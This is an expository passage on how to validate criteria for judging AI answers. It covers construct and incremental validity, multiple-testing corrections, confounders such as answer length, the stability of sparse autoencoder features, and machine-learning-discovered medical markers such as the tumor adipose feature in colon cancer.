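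Averaging more physicians' ratings reduces random disagreement but does not remove biases the physicians share. Patients' later outcomes can reveal those biases, as well as dimensions of quality that no expert knew about. If patients with kidney disease avoided ibuprofen more often after reading an answer that mentioned kidneys, that would be stronger evidence for a criterion rewarding the mention than physicians' approval of it.

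A few ibuprofen tablets rarely cause serious harm, so a study would need a very large number of patients. Researchers might settle for an earlier sign, such as whether patients mention their kidney disease, but this sign is useful only if it goes along with less harm later. Somebody must also choose the outcome, since an answer could prevent kidney injuries but leave more people in pain. Even survival, which is hard to dispute as an outcome, covers little of what a patient with a sore back wants.

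### When no single standard is good enough

Psychologists have long had this problem with qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual kind of validation study, in which an investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of whatever the test should predict, and correlates the two. (Cronbach and Meehl call this independent measure the "criterion", but here it is called the reference standard.) They proposed a different approach, construct validation, for qualities that no single measure defines well enough.

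A construct is the quality that a test is supposed to measure. The investigator states how the construct should relate to other things, then checks whether the test scores show those relations. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relations a nomological network. No single measure has to be fully trustworthy, because the evidence comes from the whole pattern.

For the ibuprofen criterion, the network might include these predictions:

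- Pharmacists who have not seen the criterion rate answers that meet it as safer.
- Patients who read such answers more often mention a relevant illness or medicine.
- The benefit is larger for questions about ibuprofen than for questions about splinters, where personal facts seldom change the advice.
- The verdicts do not simply follow the length of the answer or the number of "if" sentences.

The first two predictions concern convergent evidence, which is agreement between the criterion and other measures of the same or a related quality. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, where two independently built tests of one ability should correlate strongly. Independence matters because measures that share a flaw will agree for the wrong reason. If one judge model gives the same verdict under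 two prompts, this mostly shows the verdict is repeatable. Agreement between pharmacists' ratings and patients' behavior is stronger evidence, because the two are less likely to share errors.

The last prediction is that the criterion does not track things it should be distinct from. Evidence for this is called discriminant evidence, and it would have helped with the LMArena votes. A criterion for helpfulness should not favor answers that assist with crimes, but "fulfills the request instead of refusing" does, even though it predicts votes well.

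Construct validation also checks a measure for two faults. The measure may leave out part of the quality (construct underrepresentation). For example, a judge model might accept only illnesses as deciding facts and ignore age or other medicines. The measure may also respond to something irrelevant (construct-irrelevant variance), such as a cautious tone.

The experts' rubric can also miss relevant content, by leaving out a dimension of quality, or include irrelevant content, by rewarding a professional mannerism. Treating the physicians' list as one more imperfect measure of good advice avoids the circularity of judging new criteria by the list that omitted them.

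*Validity* (Messick, 1987) argues that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it requires several lines of evidence. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as a matter of degree that later findings can raise or lower. A criterion with good convergent evidence but no outcome data is therefore partly validated, and developers might reasonably use it to flag answers for review before using it to train a model.

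Researchers who measure things with language models seldom collect several kinds of evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks and found convergent evidence for 38 of them. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind of evidence.

If patients don't mention their illnesses more often after reading the better answers, the criterion may be bad, or the prediction about patients may have been wrong. Because developers can explain away any single failure this way, they should write down their predictions, and which ones matter most, before they see the results.

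### How much the criterion adds

A criterion can pass all these tests and still be unnecessary, because the rubric may already contain the same information. Let $X$ stand for an answer's scores on the existing criteria, $C$ for its score on the new one, and $Y$ for its score on the reference standard. Measured by squared error, the incremental validity of the new criterion is

$$\mathrm{IV}(C)=\min_f \mathbb E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]-\min_g \mathbb E\big[(Y-g(X,C))^2\big].$$

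The function $f$ gives the best prediction of $Y$ from the old criteria alone, and $g$ gives the best prediction with the new one included. The difference between their squared errors is how much error the new criterion removes. Developers should estimate it on answers that they did not use to fit $f$ and $g$, because adding a variable can never worsen the best fit to the fitting data. The study of surgical feedback made the same kind of comparison with AUROC instead of squared error.

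Incremental validity is only as good as the reference standard $Y$. If $Y$ is the experts' own rubric score, $\sum_k w_k x_k$, the check is circular because $f$ can reproduce $Y$ perfectly from the existing criteria. The first term of the formula is then zero, so every new criterion has an incremental validity of zero. If $Y$ is the LMArena vote, the criterion that punishes refusals could score very well.

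Developers often assume that $f$ is a weighted sum, but people may not combine criteria that way. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and also gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. In the function that best fitted these reviews, an extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other scores were low and about 1.2 when they were high.

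A weighted sum can't represent that pattern. It would tend to underrate papers that are strong in every respect, so a new criterion such as "excellent all round" would seem to add information that the three scores already contain. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, Kitch and Shah reduced prediction error from 0.245 to 0.217 just by replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function. A fair test of a new criterion should use such a function to combine the old criteria before adding the new one.

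### What the listed scores leave unexplained

Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. They then compute the smallest average squared error that any function of this kind could achieve on the data:

$$E_{\min}=\frac1N\min_{f\ \text{nondecreasing}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2.$$

This error was 1.251 for 27,857 human reviews from ICLR 2024, with overall ratings from 1 to 10. Even the best function therefore typically missed by about 1.1 points (the square root of 1.251). Kitch and Shah conclude that no function of the criterion scores can explain a large amount of the variation.

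Missing criteria are one possible reason for the unexplained error. Kitch and Shah suggest using the reviewers' written comments to improve predictions, and note that a reviewer may have a valid reason that the listed criteria do not capture. New criteria cannot remove more error than the listed ones leave.

But reviewers could produce the same result even with a complete list of criteria. If one cares mostly about contribution and another mostly about presentation, no single function fits both. Kitch and Shah found some support for this explanation in ratings of robot designs for a NASA competition, where evaluators scored feasibility, novelty and overall quality. The fitted function's error was 0.85 across all 3,850 evaluations, but only 0.406 across the 89 by people with expertise in both robotics and aerospace. The criteria were the same, so people with similar backgrounds may have combined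 the scores in more similar ways. Part of the drop could also be due to chance, because a flexible function can closely fit a sample as small as 89 by luck.

Coarse scales could also contribute. Two papers may both receive a 3 for soundness even though one nearly earned a 4, and the overall rating may reflect that difference. Reviewers' judgment also varies from day to day.

A small error doesn't prove that a list of criteria is complete. When language models reviewed the same ICLR papers, the error was 0.321 for GPT-4o and 1.139 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o's error may be small because its overall ratings depended almost entirely on the three scores and left out everything else that mattered. Llama's reviews were nearly as inconsistent as those of thousands of people, even though they all came from one model, so differences between reviewers can't be the only source of unexplained variation.

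In a simplified model of the 2026 conference, Kitch and Shah replaced each overall rating with the one implied by the reviewer's criterion scores, and about 16% of the accept-or-reject decisions changed. Those changes make the process fairer if the part of the ratings that the criterion scores don't explain is noise or personal taste, but some of them lead to better papers being rejected if that part contains a real unlisted dimension.

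Comparing reviewers of the same paper would help to separate these explanations. Suppose reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ the rating

$$y_{ij}=f(x_{ij})+u_i+v_{ij},$$

where $u_i$ is a remainder shared by everyone who reviews the paper and $v_{ij}$ is particular to one reviewer. If the $v_{ij}$ are independent, the covariance between two reviewers' unexplained remainders equals the variance of $u_i$. A covariance near zero would point to personal weights or noise. A clearly positive one would suggest that reviewers respond to something about the paper that their criterion scores miss. ICLR 2026 had nearly four reviews per paper, which is enough for this comparison.

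A new criterion that reduces the variance of $u_i$ captures some of what the reviewers share. That could be an unlisted dimension, a difference hidden by the coarse scales, or a shared preference for fashionable topics. Finer scales would test whether the coarse ones hid a difference. Ruling out a shared preference requires evidence that doesn't come from the reviewers, such as whether other researchers can reproduce the results.

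## How are chance findings and confounders filtered out?

Suppose a model has proposed 100 criteria, and the developer has a reference standard, such as physicians' blind ratings, for several hundred answers. Some criteria will match the ratings by luck, and others because they track answer length or another confounder. Statistical filters can remove many of both kinds, though most filters also discard some good criteria.

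Without filters, many of the patterns that models report can be false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search other models' output for patterns, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The searching models decided when they had found a pattern. The team then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that 40% to 95% were false, depending on the search method.

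### Testing on fresh data

A criterion that a model writes to explain 40 pairs of answers will usually do well on those pairs, because the model fitted it to them. The developer therefore needs to test it on pairs the model has not seen.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find how a modified model differs from the original. They divided the prompts into two sets. A language model read 20 pairs of answers from one set and wrote a hypothesis about the difference. A second language model then scored answers from the other set by how well they fitted the hypothesis, without being shown which model had written them.

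The team kept all answers to the same prompt in the same set. Otherwise a hypothesis can pass just because the test answers resemble the ones it came from. In the medical example, a criterion that works for only one question about ibuprofen would pass if answers to that question were in both sets.

To check the procedure, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, testing 36 personas in all. Nearly all the hypotheses passed the test, but only about 65% described the persona. Most of the others described a related, less specific trait. Fresh data can therefore confirm that a description matches a real difference even when a better description exists. The criterion "sounds careful" might also pass this way if careful-sounding answers often name the deciding fact.

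A criterion can also fail because there is too little data. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports a test of five hypotheses on wine data, with separate held-out examples for each hypothesis. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. The p-values ranged from 0.13 to 1.0, so none passed. On a larger dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the same procedure found all three real effects and rejected both false ones.

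### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose that 10 of the 100 proposed criteria are real and 90 are worthless. The developer tests each one on fresh data and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. There is enough data to detect a real criterion 80% of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80%. On average, the developer keeps

$$10\times 0.80=8\ \text{real criteria}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 90\times 0.05=4.5\ \text{worthless ones}.$$

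So 36% of the criteria that pass are worthless, even though each test had only a 5% chance of passing a worthless criterion. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the same example with 1,000 tests. The percentage depends heavily on what proportion of the candidates are real, which the developer doesn't know in advance. It falls to 6% if half are real and rises to 86% if only 1 in 100 is.

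The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the expected number of worthless criteria that pass falls from 4.5 to 0.045. But real criteria must also meet the stricter threshold. With the same data and a standard two-sided test, power falls from 80% to about 25%, so the developer finds only two or three of the ten real criteria. Restoring 80% power would take about 2.4 times as many answers.

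The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and keeps the first $k$ criteria. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate that the developer will tolerate, meaning the expected proportion of false findings among all findings. Bonferroni instead limits the probability of making any false finding at all. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure as common in exploratory work for this reason. The table shows roughly what each rule would give in the example.

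| Rule | Threshold for the p-value | Real criteria kept (of 10) | Worthless criteria kept (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, $q$ = 10% | about 0.006 | about 5 | about 0.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, $q$ = 5% | about 0.002 | about 4 | about 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0005 | about 2.5 | 0.045 |

A looser rule makes sense if physicians will review every criterion that passes, because a worthless one takes them a few minutes to review and losing most of the real ones is probably worse. If the criteria will go straight into training, a stricter rule makes sense.

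Whichever rule the developer uses, $m$ has to include every candidate tested, even those dropped along the way. That is awkward when a model keeps proposing criteria until the budget runs out. Madras and colleagues measure evidence with e-values, which average at most 1 when a pattern is false and which researchers can multiply together as new batches of data arrive. They keep the $k$ patterns with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number satisfying

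$$\frac{k\,E^{[k]}}{\bar K}\ge\frac1\alpha.$$

Here $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $\alpha$ is the tolerated false discovery rate, and $\bar K$ is the maximum number of patterns, which researchers must fix in advance. If they set the maximum at 200 but test only 100 patterns, each pattern needs twice as much evidence as it would with a maximum of 100.

Spending half the queries on fresh tests and applying this rule lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but also reduced the number of true patterns found by 36% on average. The team's own method, DISCO, lets $\bar K$ equal the number of patterns actually tested. In return, it limits how long the search can keep testing one pattern and how much the search can learn from earlier results. At the same 10% target, DISCO found more true patterns than the comparable methods.

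Corrections matter even more for sparse autoencoders because they can produce thousands of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the usual ways to validate these features, including reading examples and correlating features with labels, controls the false discovery rate. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) tests every feature first and has a language model name only those that pass.

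Carlson reanalyzed a survey in which 758 Americans explained in their own words why inflation had risen. Some had first read an expert's account that blamed pent-up demand. Carlson tested 5,420 features for a difference between the groups. A Bonferroni correction left 97 findings, and a method that accounts for correlations between features left 106. A looser standard, which limits the chance of five or more false findings to 5%, left 162. The findings reproduced the main result of the original researchers, who had coded the answers by hand, and included differences that the hand coding had missed, such as more mentions of greed.

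In a second survey experiment, the strict methods left three findings, all trivial, including the word "a" or "an" before "result". The looser rule left 17, including mentions of labor shortages. A strict correction favors the patterns with the strongest evidence, which are not necessarily the ones worth knowing about.

Selection also exaggerates the effects of the criteria that pass, because a real criterion is more likely to pass if luck has inflated its effect. In Colquhoun's simulations with 78% power, the true effect was 1.0, but the average estimate among significant results was 1.14. A developer who uses the measured effect to set a criterion's weight should therefore estimate the effect again on new answers.

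### Controlling for known confounders

Carlson also reanalyzed 138 workplace emails from an experiment in which randomly chosen writers could use ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT made 128 features more or less common, including the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". In the full experiment, access also raised graders' scores by 18%. The phrase may therefore predict higher grades even if no grader cares about it, because ChatGPT produces both the phrase and the better writing.

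Length can mislead in the same way. Suppose physicians have rated 400 long and 400 short answers to patients as good or not good. A feature occurs in 300 of the long answers and 100 of the short ones. The physicians rated 70% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones as good, whether or not the answers had the feature.

| | Good answers with the feature | Good answers without the feature |
|---|---|---|
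| Long | 210 of 300 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Short | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| All | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |

Overall, the feature seems to add 15 percentage points, but it adds nothing among either long or short answers. The difference appears only because most answers with the feature are long. The earlier filters would not catch this, because the p-value is about 0.00002, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005, and the difference would reappear in new data of the same kind.

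The remedy is to compare answers of similar length and then average the differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\Big(\Pr(\text{good}\mid \text{feature},g)-\Pr(\text{good}\mid \text{no feature},g)\Big),$$

where $g$ is a length group containing $n_g$ of the $n$ answers. In this example, $\Delta_{\text{adj}}$ is zero. Movva and colleagues did something similar by including the difference in word count in their regression.

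Controlling for a confounder only after the search can be too late, because the search may have returned nothing but confounded features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) therefore includes known confounders in the search itself. It cites an earlier finding that mentions of national parks help to predict a US politician's party. Public land is unevenly distributed across the states, so these mentions could reflect which state a politician represents rather than a disagreement between the parties about parks.

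Xu and colleagues start with features from a sparse autoencoder and sort the texts into groups, for example by topic. From each text's feature value $z_i$ and outcome $y_i$, they subtract the average for its group:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i-\bar z_{g(i)},\qquad \tilde y_i=y_i-\bar y_{g(i)}.$$

Only differences within groups remain. In the length example, this step completely removes the link between the feature and quality. A regression then selects the features that best predict $\tilde y_i$, with extra weight on texts from small groups so that large groups don't dominate the selection.

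This method assumes that a feature works in the same direction in every group. But naming a deciding fact, for example, might help in routine questions and waste time in emergencies, and the two effects could cancel out. The team's second method handles such cases by adding the product of each feature and each grouping variable to the regression. A feature can then qualify because of its effect in a single group.

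They tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills in which they had planted differences. When the relevant topics were rarest, an ordinary search scored 0.39 for similarity to the planted differences, where 1 is a perfect match, and the method that subtracts group averages scored 0.73. When the differences reversed direction between two periods, only the second method clearly beat the ordinary search (0.60 against 0.48). Including the grouping information in a language model's prompt did not consistently help, so telling a model to ignore length is probably no substitute for controlling for it.

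The evidence from real data is more limited. Four researchers rated how helpful the findings were for understanding political speeches or math lessons. Findings that only the new method produced averaged 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary search produced, but there were just five of each. For the lessons, the aim was to find what teachers who are good at helping students with mistakes do, setting aside how they manage behavior. The new method found that these teachers prompt students to explain concepts to one another, which could become a criterion. It also found long discussions of units of weight, which looks more like a lesson topic than good teaching.

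### What controls can miss or remove

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot correct for a confounder that the researcher leaves out. Researchers may leave one out because nobody thought of it, and it can be as odd as the eyeliner in a study of eye photographs. In the medical example, the answers that name a deciding fact might mostly come from one chatbot that is also better at medicine. Comparing answers of equal length would not remove that advantage.

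Controlling for too much is also a mistake. An answer needs extra words to explain that people with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen, and those words may be what helps the patient. If so, length is part of how the explanation improves the answer, and controlling for it removes a real difference in quality from the comparison.

The 800 answers fit this explanation just as well. Of the answers with the feature, 75% are long, compared with 25% of those without it. Suppose the feature causes this difference, because naming a deciding fact leads the writer to explain it, and that the explanation is what makes long answers better. Then the feature makes an answer 50 percentage points more likely to be long, and long answers are 30 points more likely to be good:

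$$0.50\times 0.30=0.15.$$

All 15 points would then be a real benefit. The same table is therefore consistent with both a worthless feature and a valuable one, and the developer can't determine which it is by collecting more data of this kind. The developer has to know whether the feature makes answers longer or only tends to occur in long ones.

To separate a criterion's effect from that of length, physicians could rate three versions of the same answer without knowing what had changed: the original, one that adds the deciding fact and its explanation, and one that adds an equally long passage of general advice. If they rate the version with the fact highest, extra length alone doesn't explain its advantage. Without such an experiment, developers should at least report the effect with and without the control for length. If a criterion helps only without that control, they should study it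 further rather than automatically discard it.

### Repeating the search

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features a sparse autoencoder learns often depend on its seed, the setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. This matters because one might expect a feature that reflects something real in the data to appear whatever the seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed and matched each feature with its closest counterpart. Only 30% of the features had a close match for Llama 3 8B, a language model, and 42% did for a much smaller one. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

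Many of the unmatched features still had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description was a good predictor of when it would be active. A feature can therefore pass a fidelity test and still not appear in a second run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the data but does not give a complete list of the features that a model truly uses.

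This doesn't mean that the unstable features are noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and estimated each feature's reappearance rate as

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other runs that contain a close match for feature } i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75, but most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to be rare and to respond to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments, and removing them made the autoencoder's reconstructions only slightly worse. Together, however, they covered much the same region of the model's internal states in every run. Each run seems to divide that region into different features.

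Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also found more stability than Paulo and Belrose's results might suggest. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on text embeddings, the kind of input that Movva and colleagues used. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. Common features were more likely to persist.

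These percentages don't apply directly to the 32 features that Movva and colleagues extracted from differences between answers. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders share more features across seeds, so the overlap might well be higher. A developer can measure it by repeating the search with several seeds and counting how often each criterion returns. If a language model proposes the criteria, the developer can run the same check by showing it a different sample of answers each time.

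Stability across runs is better used as a guide than as a strict filter. A criterion that returns in every run may still be confounded, since a search that picks up length once will probably pick it up again. Rare but important criteria, such as a warning for patients who take a particular medicine, may appear in only one run. The developer can test any written criterion on fresh answers, regardless of how often the search would find it.

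### Trying another population

Fresh data from the same source usually have the same confounders. Madras and colleagues note that their own checks have this limit, since a pattern may depend on how they generated the prompts. A stronger test uses different patients, answers from different chatbots, or different raters.

Suppose in a second set of 800 answers, the feature from the length example occurs in 200 of the 400 long answers and 200 of the 400 short ones. As before, 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good. Now 55% of the answers with the feature are good, and so are 55% of those without it, so the apparent 15-point benefit has disappeared. A second population can therefore expose a confounder that nobody has thought of, provided the confounder and the feature are not correlated there. If long answers have the feature more often in both populations, the false benefit will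 appear in both.

Pope and colleagues tested each hypothesis on new prompts about its own subject and on prompts about other subjects. With the planted personas, the AUC fell only from 0.94 on the same subject to 0.88 on others. On one set of prompts, hypotheses about a model with edited facts had an average AUC of 0.63 on their own subjects and 0.57 on others, which is not far above guessing. A criterion that weak might be useful for one kind of question but shouldn't go into a general rubric.

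A finding can be true of one group and fail to replicate in another. The conflicting preferences about refusals on LMArena and in HH-RLHF may both be real, because the two groups of raters wanted different things. If naming a deciding fact helps patients writing from home but not nurses who already have the chart, the developer should limit the criterion to the patients.

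## What did it take to confirm features discovered by machine learning?

A criterion that survives the statistical filters is a good candidate, but someone still has to show that it means what its name suggests and that it matters. Three research projects on images give an idea of how much work this takes. In each, a neural network picked up a pattern that experts had not listed, and people then had to name and test it. The projects dealt with colon tumors, medical photographs and X-rays, and judges' decisions to jail defendants.

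### A new marker in colon cancer

Only a small share of patients with stage II colorectal cancer benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, and doctors have trouble identifying them. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict survival from microscope slides of stage II and III tumors. They gave it only the slides and a record of which patients had died of the disease, without specifying any features to look for.

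The model predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.70 on 1,239 patients whose slides were not used in training, and 0.69 on 738 more recent patients. Adding its score to nine standard clinical features raised their AUC by 0.055 for the earlier patients and 0.038 for the later ones. The slides therefore contained some information about survival that the standard features did not contain.

To find out what this information was, the team tried to reproduce the model's scores from things that people understand. They measured success by the share of variance explained,

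$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2},$$

with an adjustment for the number of features. Here $s_i$ is the model's score for patient $i$, $\hat s_i$ is the score predicted from the chosen features, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The standard clinical features, such as tumor depth, spread to the lymph nodes and the patient's age, explained only 18% of the variance.

The team then cut the slides into small patches and sorted them by appearance into 200 clusters, using embeddings from a network trained on ordinary photographs. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of tumor patches that fell in each cluster. These percentages explained 73% of the variance in scores for the earlier patients and 80% for the later ones.

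High figures like these describe the model's scores, not survival, so they don't show that the clusters matter to patients. One of the ten clusters the team examined closely consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumor. This cluster was associated with lower risk scores among the earlier patients, so the model's scores may have depended partly on blur, but the association was not statistically significant among the later patients.

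Pathologists described another, more promising cluster as small clumps of tumor cells, moderately to poorly differentiated (no longer much like normal tissue), next to fat. The team named it the tumor adipose feature. Its patches had the highest average risk score of all 200 clusters. More importantly, the amount of this feature in a tumor predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole model, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

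Colon tumors often meet fat once they have grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and doctors already record how deep a tumor has grown. The new feature might therefore have only reflected tumor depth. To check, the team repeated the analysis within a single depth category, T3, and the feature was still associated with worse survival.

People also had to be able to recognize the feature. Five people studied 50 example patches, practiced on 50 more with feedback, and then judged 200 new ones. They agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% to 95.5% of the new patches. This is a human version of the fidelity test for sparse autoencoder features, and most of those features score much lower.

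All five had co-authored the paper, however, and every patient came from the same center in Graz, Austria. The team had also explored the clusters only after running the model on the validation patients, so it had not predicted that this feature would matter. After the 2021 study, the tumor adipose feature was well described but still needed an independent test.

### Testing the marker without the model

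In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues ran that test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, without using the model, on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists learned to recognize the feature from the Graz images, then examined every tumor slide under an ordinary microscope without knowing which patients had died. They recorded whether the feature was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread. The team had decided in advance to count it as present if it was in several places or widespread.

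The main result was a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.25. At any given time, in other words, patients with the feature were dying at a rate about 55% higher than patients without it, after adjusting for cancer stage. The amount of the feature turned out to matter a great deal:

| Extent of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
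|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 2.29 |

All of the extra risk was in the widespread group. The team's definition of "present" combined these 63 patients with 31 others who seemed to be at no extra risk, which weakened the main result. But the team had fixed the definition in advance, so they couldn't choose whichever cutoff looked best.

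The yes-or-no score had a hazard ratio of 1.86 for death from the cancer, but the result was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.95 to 3.62).

The study had little power to detect a difference because only 36 patients had died of the cancer, compared with 123 deaths overall, so this result isn't evidence against the feature. Widespread presence of the feature did significantly predict death from the cancer.

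The effect was smaller than the hazard ratio of 2.5 that the team had assumed, based on earlier data, when choosing the number of patients. Selection had probably inflated the earlier estimate, and two people judging whole slides also measure something slightly different from an algorithm counting patches.

The feature still added information about survival to what doctors already record. After the team also adjusted for age, sex, tumor grade, tumor type, tumor location and invasion of small vessels, widespread presence of the feature had a hazard ratio of 1.79 for death from any cause and 2.19 for death from the cancer, though the second result was only just significant (p = 0.047).

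The two pathologists chose the same one of the four levels in 72% of cases. They agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. That is well above the kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 that L'Imperio and colleagues cite for lymphovascular invasion on standard slides, a feature pathologists routinely report. A new criterion shouldn't have to meet a much higher standard of agreement than the ones already in use.

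The study was done in a new country with new patients and new readers, which is much more testing than most proposed criteria get. It was not fully independent, since several members of the discovery team were also authors. It also involved only one hospital and two pathologists, who had practiced together beforehand.

### A similar marker found by eye

Meanwhile, pathologists in Germany had noticed a similar feature without using a model. They called it SARIFA (Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas). A tumor has it if a gland or a small group of tumor cells at the invading edge touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

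In 2024, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compared the two markers in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They reviewed 175 patches that the Graz study had published as examples of the tumor adipose feature, and 66.9% showed SARIFA. All 25 of the most typical examples did. None of 125 patches without the feature showed SARIFA.

Two independent methods identified the feature, which is strong evidence for it. Experts could find it on their own, even though it was missing from the standard clinical list.

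The comparison also suggested defining the feature more narrowly, by direct contact between tumor cells and fat. In a public collection of colorectal tumors, Reitsam and colleagues found 138 without SARIFA. In 45 of these, which had the tumor adipose feature, tumor cells lay near fat without touching it. Patients with those 45 tumors did not have significantly worse survival than patients with the other 93, though their overall survival tended to be shorter (p = 0.22). Direct contact may therefore account for most of the risk. But with only 45 such tumors, and mostly one slide for each, the analysis could easily have missed a smaller effect of being near fat.

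Something similar could happen with the ibuprofen criterion. Naming a fact that would change the advice might help only if patients can tell whether it applies to them. The original criterion would then reward both "if you take warfarin" and "if your renal function is impaired," even though only the first would be useful.

None of these three papers tested whether patients live longer if doctors use the feature to choose treatments.

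### Changing one thing in a medical image

The colon cancer team found its feature by sorting existing patches. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, instead generated new images in which only one thing had changed. Their method, StylEx, shows which visible details affect a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. They applied it to eight prediction tasks using photographs of the outside of the eye and the retina, and chest X-rays.

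Researchers first trained a classifier, for example to predict from a photograph of the eye whether a patient has low hemoglobin. Then they trained an image generator to redraw each photograph so that it looked like the original and the classifier gave it nearly the same prediction. Keeping the prediction nearly the same forces the generator to preserve details that the classifier uses, even ones a person would overlook.

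The generator has many internal settings, each of which tends to control one visible attribute. Let $s$ be the settings that reproduce a particular image, $G$ the generator, and $C$ the probability that the classifier assigns to the condition. The effect of setting $j$ is

$$\Delta_j=C\big(G(s+\lambda\sigma_j e_j)\big)-C\big(G(s)\big),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the setting's standard deviation, $\lambda$ is a fixed step size, and $e_j$ indicates that only setting $j$ changes. The team moved each setting up and down and looked for those that changed the probability by more than 0.15 in many images. They dropped settings that pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

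The result is two images of what looks like the same eye, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Such an image is called a counterfactual because it shows how the photograph would look if one thing were different. Older methods mostly produce heatmaps, which can show that the eyelid matters but not whether its color, shape or thickness does.

However, $\Delta_j$ measures only the classifier's response, so it can show that the classifier responds to pale eyelids but not whether people with pale eyelids have higher blood sugar.

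### Known signs and false ones

Lang and colleagues included tasks with known answers as positive controls, which are tests that a working method should pass. For cataracts, StylEx brought out the spoke-shaped opacities that doctors look for. It also brought out an enlarged left side of the heart for abnormal chest X-rays and widened retinal veins for smoking.

These controls make it more believable that the method can find real signs, but not that any particular new attribute is real. For the hemoglobin classifier, the same procedure produced both less prominent blood vessels on the surface of the eye, which are a recognized sign of low hemoglobin, and thicker, denser eyeliner, which is a false sign.

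To tell them apart, the team showed the image pairs to a panel that included clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers. In a shorter account with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the panel's four categories:

- a known association
- an association that appears in the clinical literature and could use further statistical study
- a new association that deserves investigation
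- an association that is probably due to confounding or another bias

The eyeliner attribute belongs in the last category. Women wear more eyeliner than men and tend to have lower hemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and adding eyeliner made it more likely to predict female, which fits the explanation well. A more direct test would compare women of the same age who do and don't wear eyeliner.

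Pale eyelid margins, which raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar, were possibly a new finding. The panel suggested the pallor might reflect disease of the small oil glands in the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes. But it also listed irritants, medicines, hygiene and makeup as other possible causes. The classifier behind this attribute was one of the weakest in the study, with an AUC of 0.70 against a target of about 0.8.

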